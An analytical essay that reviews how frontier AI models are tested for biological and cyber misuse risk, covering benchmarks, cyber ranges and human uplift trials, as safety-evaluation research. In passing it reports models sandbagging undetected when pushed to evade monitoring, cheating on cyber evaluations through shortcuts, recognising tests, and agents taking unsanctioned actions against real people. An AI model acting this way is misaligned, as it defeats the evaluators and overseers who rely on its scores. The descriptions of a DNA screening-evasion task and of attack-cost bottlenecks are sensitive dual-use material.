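Models had been improving quickly before o3. Cai reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median expert on VCT. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tracked 27 models over three years and found that the top score on VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold.

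Scores have risen more slowly since then. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the model scored 52.0% on the full VCT, the highest score SecureBio had recorded and better than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also ran three newer benchmarks. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that specialists consider especially likely to be misused. World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that only a few specialists have, and a grader checks the open-ended answers against a list of required points and disqualifying errors.

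Later in the year, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared the company's open model, Beam, with 12 other open models on the same four tests.

| Test | Questions | Human experts | GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | Best of 13 open models (Reflection AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full test | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% | not tested |
| VCT, text-only part of a revised version | 107 | 21.1% | not tested | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
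| MBCT | 200 | median below 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | 100 | median below 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| WCB | 96 | mean below 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The two groups of results are not perfectly comparable, because the number of attempts differed and Reflection AI used a July 2026 release of HPCT. But the best open models are close to GPT-5.5 on every test that both took, and slightly ahead on MBCT. All 13 open models beat the expert reference on HPCT, with the lowest scoring 48.3%. If a lack of this kind of knowledge was the main obstacle for attackers, models that anyone can download and no developer can withdraw have now removed it.

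### When the model does the work itself

A model that can use software may help an attacker more than one that only answers questions. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested models as agents, which means that each model could write and run programs, use biology software and, on two of the three tasks, search the web. The tasks represent steps on the way to obtaining a hazardous piece of DNA:

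- *Fragment Design*: design short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a specified sequence.
- *Screening Evasion*: design an order that the safety checks used by DNA suppliers would fail to flag.
- *Liquid Handling Robot*: write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

A computer checks each answer against fixed criteria and gives partial credit for each one the answer meets. For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited people with a doctorate in biology, or equivalent experience, who had programmed in Python for at least two years. Participants worked without AI for up to five hours per task and received $200 for each task they finished.

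| Task | Experts' average score (number of experts) | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 (12) | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 (13) | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 (9) | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Models did worst on Screening Evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any published method for that task, while the other two draw on well-documented techniques. Three of the eight models refused every Screening Evasion attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, so their report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks overstates the evidence for this one.

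The median expert was also easy to beat. The averages and percentiles that Liu and colleagues published imply that on Fragment Design one expert got full marks, four scored about 0.75, and the other seven scored zero or close to it. On Screening Evasion, the bottom seven of the 13 experts must have averaged less than 0.05. Many of these people presumably knew the biology but could not turn it into a working program in the time allowed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally use a design tool for such work instead of writing code, and that they could have got better results from their experts. I think the scores are good evidence that models can do these tasks but weak evidence that they do them better than a practising biologist.

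Liu and colleagues checked the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model. A person gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit and photographs of the robot, ran the programs it wrote and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced DNA with the expected sequence. The success rate was lower in simulation, probably because the model often didn't check its own work there, whereas in the laboratory the person kept running the program until the errors were gone. The automated score therefore understated what the model could do with a helper who contributed no biology. However, three runs with a harmless commercial kit and a liquid-handling robot are weak evidence about what someone working by hand could do with the model's help.

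SecureBio's ABLE benchmark tests how well AI agents use specialised AI tools to design proteins. RAND, a US research organisation, sees a gap in this area because few benchmarks test whether agents can choose and use such tools. ABLE has nine tasks, from planning a project to picking the most promising designs. SecureBio could conclude little about GPT-5.5 from the benchmark because the model often refused most of the tasks.

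### Scoring a refusal

A model that refuses 35% of the questions and gets 65% of the others right scores 42% if refusals count as wrong answers and 65% if the evaluator leaves them out. The lower figure underestimates what someone could get from the model after finding a way around its refusals. The higher figure may be too high or too low, because the refused questions are probably the most hazardous and may differ in difficulty from the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got a higher refusal-corrected score than GPT-5.5 on HPCT, but it refused over 90% of the test.

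A model can also refuse and still give part of the answer. When GPT-5.5 refused to help with Screening Evasion, it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. On one ABLE task, it began every run with a refusal but still earned points because the "safer alternative" it offered met some of the original task's criteria. Counting refusals would have made the model look safer than it was. A score is useful for a rule-out test only if the model was trying to answer.

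### What a saturated test can still show

Ho and Berg concluded that biological evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make a bioweapon. In effect, they treated benchmarks as tests for ruling out that ability. They found VCT the most informative of the common benchmarks because it is difficult and tests practical knowledge, but they were still sceptical about inferring uplift from any test in this format.

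They were more critical of the evaluations that companies had designed privately. For one trial, Anthropic had set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about testing for biological risk. Anyone can test open models, and outsiders have since tested some of them. Reflection AI's comparison includes models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

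Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt that AI adds much biological risk. One is that laboratory work requires physical skill that comes only with practice. The other is that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The existing tests barely addressed either objection. Ho and Berg thought the first was somewhat overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. On the second, they noted that many people already have access to laboratories. Since the tests could not resolve the question, they thought Anthropic was largely right to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

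SecureBio has answered this kind of criticism in general terms. It accepts that the link between benchmark scores and potential for harm is poorly understood, but argues that a benchmark usually lasts for a few generations of models. If each new benchmark comes into use before the old one saturates, evaluators can run both on the same models and keep a continuous record. SecureBio now publishes such a record on a dashboard, which combines more than a dozen measures into one index. The record shows how fast models are improving, but not at what point the improvement becomes dangerous. SecureBio warns that a small gain in score can produce a sudden jump in practical usefulness.

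The claim that a nearly saturated test still contains information has better support. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer tell models apart but some still do, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real risk.

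An overall score can hide such gains. Suppose every model answers the same 160 of a test's 200 questions correctly, and a new model raises the top score from 85% to 90%. It has doubled the number of correct answers on the other 40 questions, from 10 to 20, and those are the only questions that still distinguish between models. They may not be closer to the real bottlenecks, though, since a question can be difficult merely because it is obscure.

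The best VCT scores are only a little over 50%, so the test can still separate one model from another. But GPT-5.5 has beaten every expert who took it, so comparing models with experts can no longer measure further progress. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, the outgoing leader of SecureBio's AI work calls measuring AI beyond the level of all human experts an especially pressing and neglected problem. It is difficult partly because experts write the answer keys. When a model that is better than the experts disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong, and only an experiment can show which is right.

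### Leaked answers and secret questions

Leakage occurs when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer without working it out. Suppose 60 of 200 questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only 40% of the others. It scores 58%, although it would get only about 40% of new questions right. SecureBio recommends keeping some questions private and comparing the model's scores on the private and public questions. It also recommends canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data.

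Leakage makes a model look more capable than it is, so it can cause a false alarm but does not undermine a finding that a model lacks an ability. Underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous. SecureBio warns that once regulation or a company's own safety policy depends on a score, a developer has a reason to train the model to do badly on the test while its ability keeps growing. A model that recognises a test may also underperform without anyone intending it.

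Keeping a test secret protects against leakage but limits outside scrutiny. Liu and colleagues withheld their Screening Evasion prompt for safety reasons. They had also worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but several models identified that purpose and refused.

### Better reporting and better questions

McCaslin and colleagues address the reporting problem. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and drew up STREAM, a standard for what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. It has six parts:

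1. *Threat relevance*: what threat the test concerns, which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and an example question with an answer.
2. *Construction and scoring*: how many questions there are, who checked them and how answers are graded.
3. *Elicitation*: exactly which version of the model was tested, with which safeguards switched on, and how evaluators tried to get its best performance.
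4. *Model performance*: average or best scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
5. *Baseline*: who the human participants were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's.
6. *Interpretation*: what the developer concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

If publishing a detail would be hazardous, the developer shows it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement instead.

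Reflection AI's report is more useful because it gives the number of questions, the scoring rule and the number of runs, and explains what each test does not measure. But for three of the four tests in the table, it gives only an upper limit for the experts' median or mean score, so readers cannot tell how far ahead the models are. Checking the report against STREAM would reveal this omission, but STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully while using a test that had little to do with any real bottleneck.

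Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, try to improve the tests. They argue that average scores on existing benchmarks are misleading because the benchmarks are large collections of loosely related questions. Suppose a test has 40 questions, five on each of eight tasks, and two models each get 10 right. One model's correct answers are spread across all eight tasks, so it gives complete help with none of them. The other gets every question right on two tasks, so it gives complete help with both. Both models score 25%, but the second is more useful to an attacker who is stuck on one of those two tasks.

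Their framework therefore starts with a biological attack and divides it into broad categories of activity, then into elements and specific tasks. For each task, it lists the questions an attacker would need to answer, and evaluators turn these into prompts for the model. They aim to find prompts that conventional search tools cannot answer, so choosing the questions already involves a comparison with existing tools. Evaluators can then add up the results by task or category to see where a model would help most.

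The framework also accounts for the attacker's skill. A state laboratory might ask about advanced techniques, while a small extremist group would need help with the basics. Ackerman and colleagues consider low-skill attackers important because they are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model. This is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's finding about powerful actors because that finding concerns successful attacks, not attempts. A practical drawback of testing for low-skill attackers is that they may ask the same questions as ordinary beginners, so a developer who blocked those questions would also block students.

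The framework also adds operational work that involves little biology, such as avoiding detection and choosing a target. It includes the decision to attempt an attack, since access to a model might make someone more confident of success. Biology benchmarks generally don't test these steps, although a general-purpose model may be good at them.

Ackerman and colleagues admit that the list of tasks may still omit routes that real attackers would find. The framework so far covers only bacterial threats. The 2025 paper describes the framework's structure but does not test any models, so it does not show whether grouping questions by task would change which models look most dangerous.

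## Automated tests of cyber skills and simulated networks

Skilled people already carry out every step of a cyberattack, so a model that can do one of the steps may only make the attack cheaper rather than remove a barrier. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's framework for finding where this could happen. DeepMind studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, using data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group that covered 20 countries. From these it derived seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service, and looked for the phases where AI could cut the attacker's costs most.

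### Which phases cost the most

DeepMind asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 or later. For each phase of an attack, an expert estimated how many days a Google specialist of median skill would need without AI, and what that person would have to buy. DeepMind valued the specialist's time at $500,000 a year and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

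| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Stealing the data or doing the damage | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the software | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing it | 2 | 3% |

An attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of its phases, while its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each phase. A model that halved the cost of preparing the malicious software would make the average attack 18% cheaper, while one that halved the cost of installation would save less than 2%. Even if preparation became free, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford only about 1.6 times as many attacks.

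These shares are rough. One or two experts estimated the cost of each attack, and a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raises the average cost of the damage phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The method also assumes a professional attacker, so a phase with a small share of the cost, such as one that takes a specialist two days, may still be impossible for a novice.

DeepMind then tested an experimental version of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model on 50 CTFs chosen to cover the bottlenecks. Flynn and colleagues say DeepMind created this benchmark. DeepMind says in the third version of its technical paper that it took the tasks from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. The results below also come from that version.

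The model solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks about hiding an attack and 30% on writing malicious software, but only 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. DeepMind concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The model often made syntax errors in its commands or kept trying small variations of one idea. DeepMind allowed it only 30 commands per task.

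Those scores are now out of date, but Flynn and colleagues also observed that cyber evaluations often overlook how attackers stay hidden and keep their access over a long period. This is still a problem with the tests of 2026.

### What a capture-the-flag task leaves out

A CTF, with its single weak system and hidden string, isolates one skill, such as working out how an unfamiliar program behaves. Its designer has already done much of the attacker's work by choosing the target and making sure it has a flaw. If the model makes a mistake, it can usually try again without consequences, whereas a clumsy attempt on a real network may crash a machine or alert its owner. Nobody in a CTF is looking for intruders or closing the gaps they use. Some CTFs, like DeepMind's tasks on hiding, restore one of these difficulties but not the others.

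A CTF can be harder than a real attack in that the model cannot choose another target. A criminal who only wants money can try many organisations and give up on those that resist. A model that could break into 2% of small companies would get into about 20 of every 1,000 it tried, although a score of 2% on a test would look harmless.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its CTFs by the skill they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time at that level. It completed more than 85% of apprentice tasks, according to the trade publication UC Today.

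These scores matter for the safety case that Goemans and colleagues proposed, which requires that a model not raise a non-expert to apprentice level. A model that completes most apprentice tasks by itself can very probably raise a non-expert to that level, so its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer has to rely on safeguards instead, or show that real attacks require something the CTFs do not test.

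### From single skills to a whole attack

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can link many skills together. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network and must work through several machines to reach data in a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones. It describes the agent as a standard design with common security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

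Claude Opus 4.6, the best model before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Even without a precise rate, the successes show that a model can complete the whole chain without help.

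The average number of steps completed is also a poor predictor of whether a model will finish. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16, as Opus 4.6 did, would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. That would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so some of the later steps may be much harder than the rest. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts stopped after about 18 steps on average. A model that is stuck at one hard step may need only a small improvement to finish.

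AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it at first, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the sections with ordinary office technology. Each step in a range depends on the ones before it, so an early failure leaves the later steps untested. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

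### Did single tasks predict the result?

Capture-the-flag (CTF) scores did little to predict how well Mythos Preview would do on The Last Ones, a simulated network. UC Today describes its results on isolated tasks as broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview was the only one of the four to finish The Last Ones.

The product model explains how this can happen. If every step is equally hard and any failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time will finish a 32-step chain 30% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. A difference of two percentage points on single tasks is too small for most CTF suites to detect, but it doubles the rate of completed attacks. Single-task scores therefore become less informative about long attacks as they approach 100%, which is also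 when such attacks become possible.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found the same pattern when comparing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on single tasks rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage operations, average success rose from 27% to 59%. In both comparisons the stronger model did better on the long tasks, as expected, but the single-task scores did not show by how much.

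AISI also tries to measure progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It labels each task in its narrow suite, which tests separate skills, with the time a human expert would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time, measured from late 2024, to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

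At the February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to roughly 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the February estimate would not have predicted this result from any plausible starting point.

AISI acknowledges weaknesses in the measure. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure how far beyond that length the newest models could go. Other evidence supports the general pace before Mythos Preview. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate tests of software engineering imply 4.2 months.

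This rapid progress also affects comparisons with what attackers already have. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An analyst who judges a new closed model by its advantage over open ones is therefore measuring a temporary difference. However, AISI cautions that the finding cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the latest jump in closed models' performance.

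### How the test conditions move a score

Scores depend heavily on how many tokens evaluators let the model use. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

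Evaluators limit budgets because they have to run many tasks many times, so their limits don't show what an attacker can afford. An attacker may also need only one success. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. At that average, a task that the model solves once in 20 attempts would cost an attacker about $200 in computing.

Token budgets also affect the measured trend. AISI calculates its time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable over the years and partly because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low limit holds them back more than older ones and can make progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that raising the limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.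 The Decoder's report on the same research says that success rates rose by as much as 25 percent, with notable gains in cybersecurity.

Supporting software also affects how well a model performs, as the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo showed. In the budget experiment, AISI gave models a tool that condensed their earlier work so that they could keep track of long attempts. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from this software rather than the models. An attacker with better software than AISI's simple agent might get more out of the same model, while an amateur might get less.

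Evaluators often remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do. In a statement quoted by Mobile Europe, AISI says that it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests, and that this is common practice. OpenAI also says that it obtained its published cyber results for Astra with a special level of access, not with the default version. Such scores indicate what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past its safeguards. To estimate the risk from the public version, an analyst would also need to know how often attackers manage either.

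Models sometimes succeed at a task without using the skill it was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A scorer that checks only for the hidden string gives full marks to a model that obtained it by a shortcut. The score then overstates the intended skill, but an unintended way into a system can also be useful to an attacker. Evaluators have to read the record of each attempt to tell whether the model exploited a flaw in the exercise or showed an ability that would work elsewhere.

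### When a model recognises the test

Evaluations are difficult to hide from the models being tested. When AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform, the agent identified the institute by name despite AISI's initial countermeasures. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

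A model that recognises a test could lower its score by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model able to solve 60% of tasks recognised 41% of them as tests and deliberately failed those, it would score only 35%. Astra's high cyber scores give no sign that it held back on the cyber tests. But the finding weakens any future argument that relies on a low score, because evaluators could not be confident of noticing the deception.

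OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended. Awareness that it is being tested can also raise a model's score on a capability test, because a model trained to refuse real attacks has less reason to refuse an exercise. According to OpenAI, the instructions in a July 2026 AISI exercise told agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise. Attackers can also claim that their attack is an exercise, so the higher score may still be the relevant one.

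That exercise also showed that a model may not recognise where a test ends. Agents with internet access took unsanctioned action, in some cases directed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's incident report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model recognises when it is being tested.

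### Real software and active defenders

The newest tests remove one artificial feature of CTFs, the planted flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each gives the model a goal that evaluators can verify, but nobody has prepared a way to reach it. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

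| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predicted difficulty matched the models' results poorly. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The difficulty groups may differ in size and in the kinds of system they contain, so small differences mean little. Still, difficulty for people, or as experts imagine it, is an unreliable scale for models, and a developer who set a safety threshold at "hard" and expected models to pass "medium" first could get the order wrong.

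Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including a widely used database system. These are stronger evidence than a CTF score because the model could not have memorized the answers. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known flaws, OpenAI worried that answers had leaked into its training data and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memorization alone cannot explain its advantage.

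However, a successful attack takes more than a flaw in one product. Astra took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get through it. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI rates the model at its Critical level of cyber capability, which refers to "many well-protected systems". The two descriptions are compatible only if a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

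In Irregular's single-task tests, Astra scored 100% on two skills but only 52% on evading detection, where Sol scored 51%. Evading detection had been Gemini 2.0 Flash's best category, but DeepMind suspected that those tasks were easier because they required fewer exact commands in a row. The difference probably comes from the tasks, so it is unsafe to generalize from either result about what AI is good at.

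Evasion matters much more on a defended network than on AISI's ranges, which as of spring 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 60% of attempts, and a defender has an independent 5% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each step. The model would go unnoticed through all 32 steps only 19% of the time, and its completion rate would fall from 60% to 12%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to 43%. Evaluators do not know which detection rate is closer to the truth for any real network, and the current ranges cannot measure it.

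AISI said in May 2026 that it was developing new ranges and adding active defences. In July it ran seven models on an existing range and a new one, for 122 attempts in total, according to its account of the incident. By early October, neither AISI nor Irregular appeared to have published results from a range with active defenders.

The closest published substitute is a case study in which AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. They worked on a staging copy whose detection systems and defences, AISI says, exactly mirror those of the live platform. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing. This is good evidence that models can find mistakes in a real, defended system, but it comes from one platform, and the people directing the models worked for its owner.

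The missing defenders matter more for some targets than for others. AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but AISI would not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so an undefended range may be fairly realistic for them.

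## Trials in which people answer biology problems with and without AI

In a human trial, researchers give people a problem and compare those who have a model with a control group without one. Benchmarks have no control group. The trial's result also depends on the users, who may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake or ignore a right answer. Anthropic argues that a quiz cannot show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, and that evaluations should involve people.

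In one of the earliest exercises, in 2023, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous biological agents widely accessible. The exercise had no control group, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* objects that the organisers did not check what people could find online without a chatbot.

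### RAND's planning teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared attack plans written with and without language models from summer 2023. Teams of three researchers played non-state attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two unnamed models. These 12 teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member.

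Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. RAND then took the geometric mean of each plan's biology and operations scores, which is the square root of their product. A well-organised plan still fails if its biology doesn't work, and the geometric mean reflects this better than an ordinary average because it falls further when one score is low. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

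Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not help with planning a biological attack, but 12 teams are too few to support that conclusion. Their published scores give a 95% interval for the models' effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, and a gain of 0.8 would have been substantial for plans that averaged about 3.5.

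Refusals also weakened the test. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searches. The other refused less often, but it was slow and its users had to check its answers. We cannot infer from a null result, one with no clear effect, what the first model would have contributed without its safeguards.

The choice of team members seemed to matter more than access to a model. RAND added two teams that had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. Both had a model and scored 1.25 and 2.12. RAND had no similar team without a model, so it could not tell whether AI had helped them. A third added team, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Its chat records showed that it succeeded on the biology mainly by carefully reading scientific papers. Its score may also be too high, because its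 plan was not part of the specialists' joint discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with shorter tasks. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well.

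Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five tasks to represent the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task was about a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable method. Graders, who did not know which participants had used GPT-4, scored accuracy from 1 to 10. A participant who missed an early step got no points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task.

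GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. It raised completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. OpenAI notes that the accuracy result would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure.

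The correction guards against chance findings, which become more likely as researchers make more comparisons, but it also makes real effects harder to detect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants give 50 comparisons. With 25 people on each side, correcting for all 50 would raise the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.2. OpenAI pointed out that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas in this kind of test a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

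Only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions without refusing, so their larger gain does not show that experts benefit more from AI. The students had the standard version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web. Participants typically took 20 to 30 minutes per task, and only two of the 100 ran out of time, so the time limit was probably not a major obstacle.

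### What critics wanted from later trials

In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* criticised these studies for small samples and incomplete reporting. For example, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without saying how many people took part. Gryphon Scientific was also involved in three of the four studies reviewed, so the studies were not fully independent of one another.

The review also recommended studying the whole attack chain, not only access to information. It concluded that the available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, but the trials could not support this conclusion because they were too small to detect a moderate gain and so could not rule one out.

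Later trials addressed some of the criticisms by using stronger models, often without safeguards, and in some cases by giving participants much more time. Dependence on one contractor continued, as Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024 and later graded Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. The trials described below also involve only written or computer-based work, so they do not show how a gain in planning affects the physical steps.

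### Novices with up to 13 hours

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most extensive of these later studies, which compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They could compare the models' answers, as a real attacker might.

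The study had two groups of participants:

- Ten people from mostly non-scientific fields, such as English and film, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison.
- Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer-based tasks. Each typically did one task, either with or without models.

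Participants submitted their best answer and their confidence in it every 30 minutes. The longest task, Long-Form Virology, allowed up to 13 hours, including two hours to read a scientific paper.

The main result was that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This odds ratio compares correct answers divided by incorrect ones, so it differs from the ratio of the two groups' accuracy, called the risk ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.5. The two ratios are fairly close only because correct answers were rare. If the control group had scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81%, only 1.6 times the control group's accuracy.

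The size of the gain varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment Design, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Screening Evasion, from ABC-Bench | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

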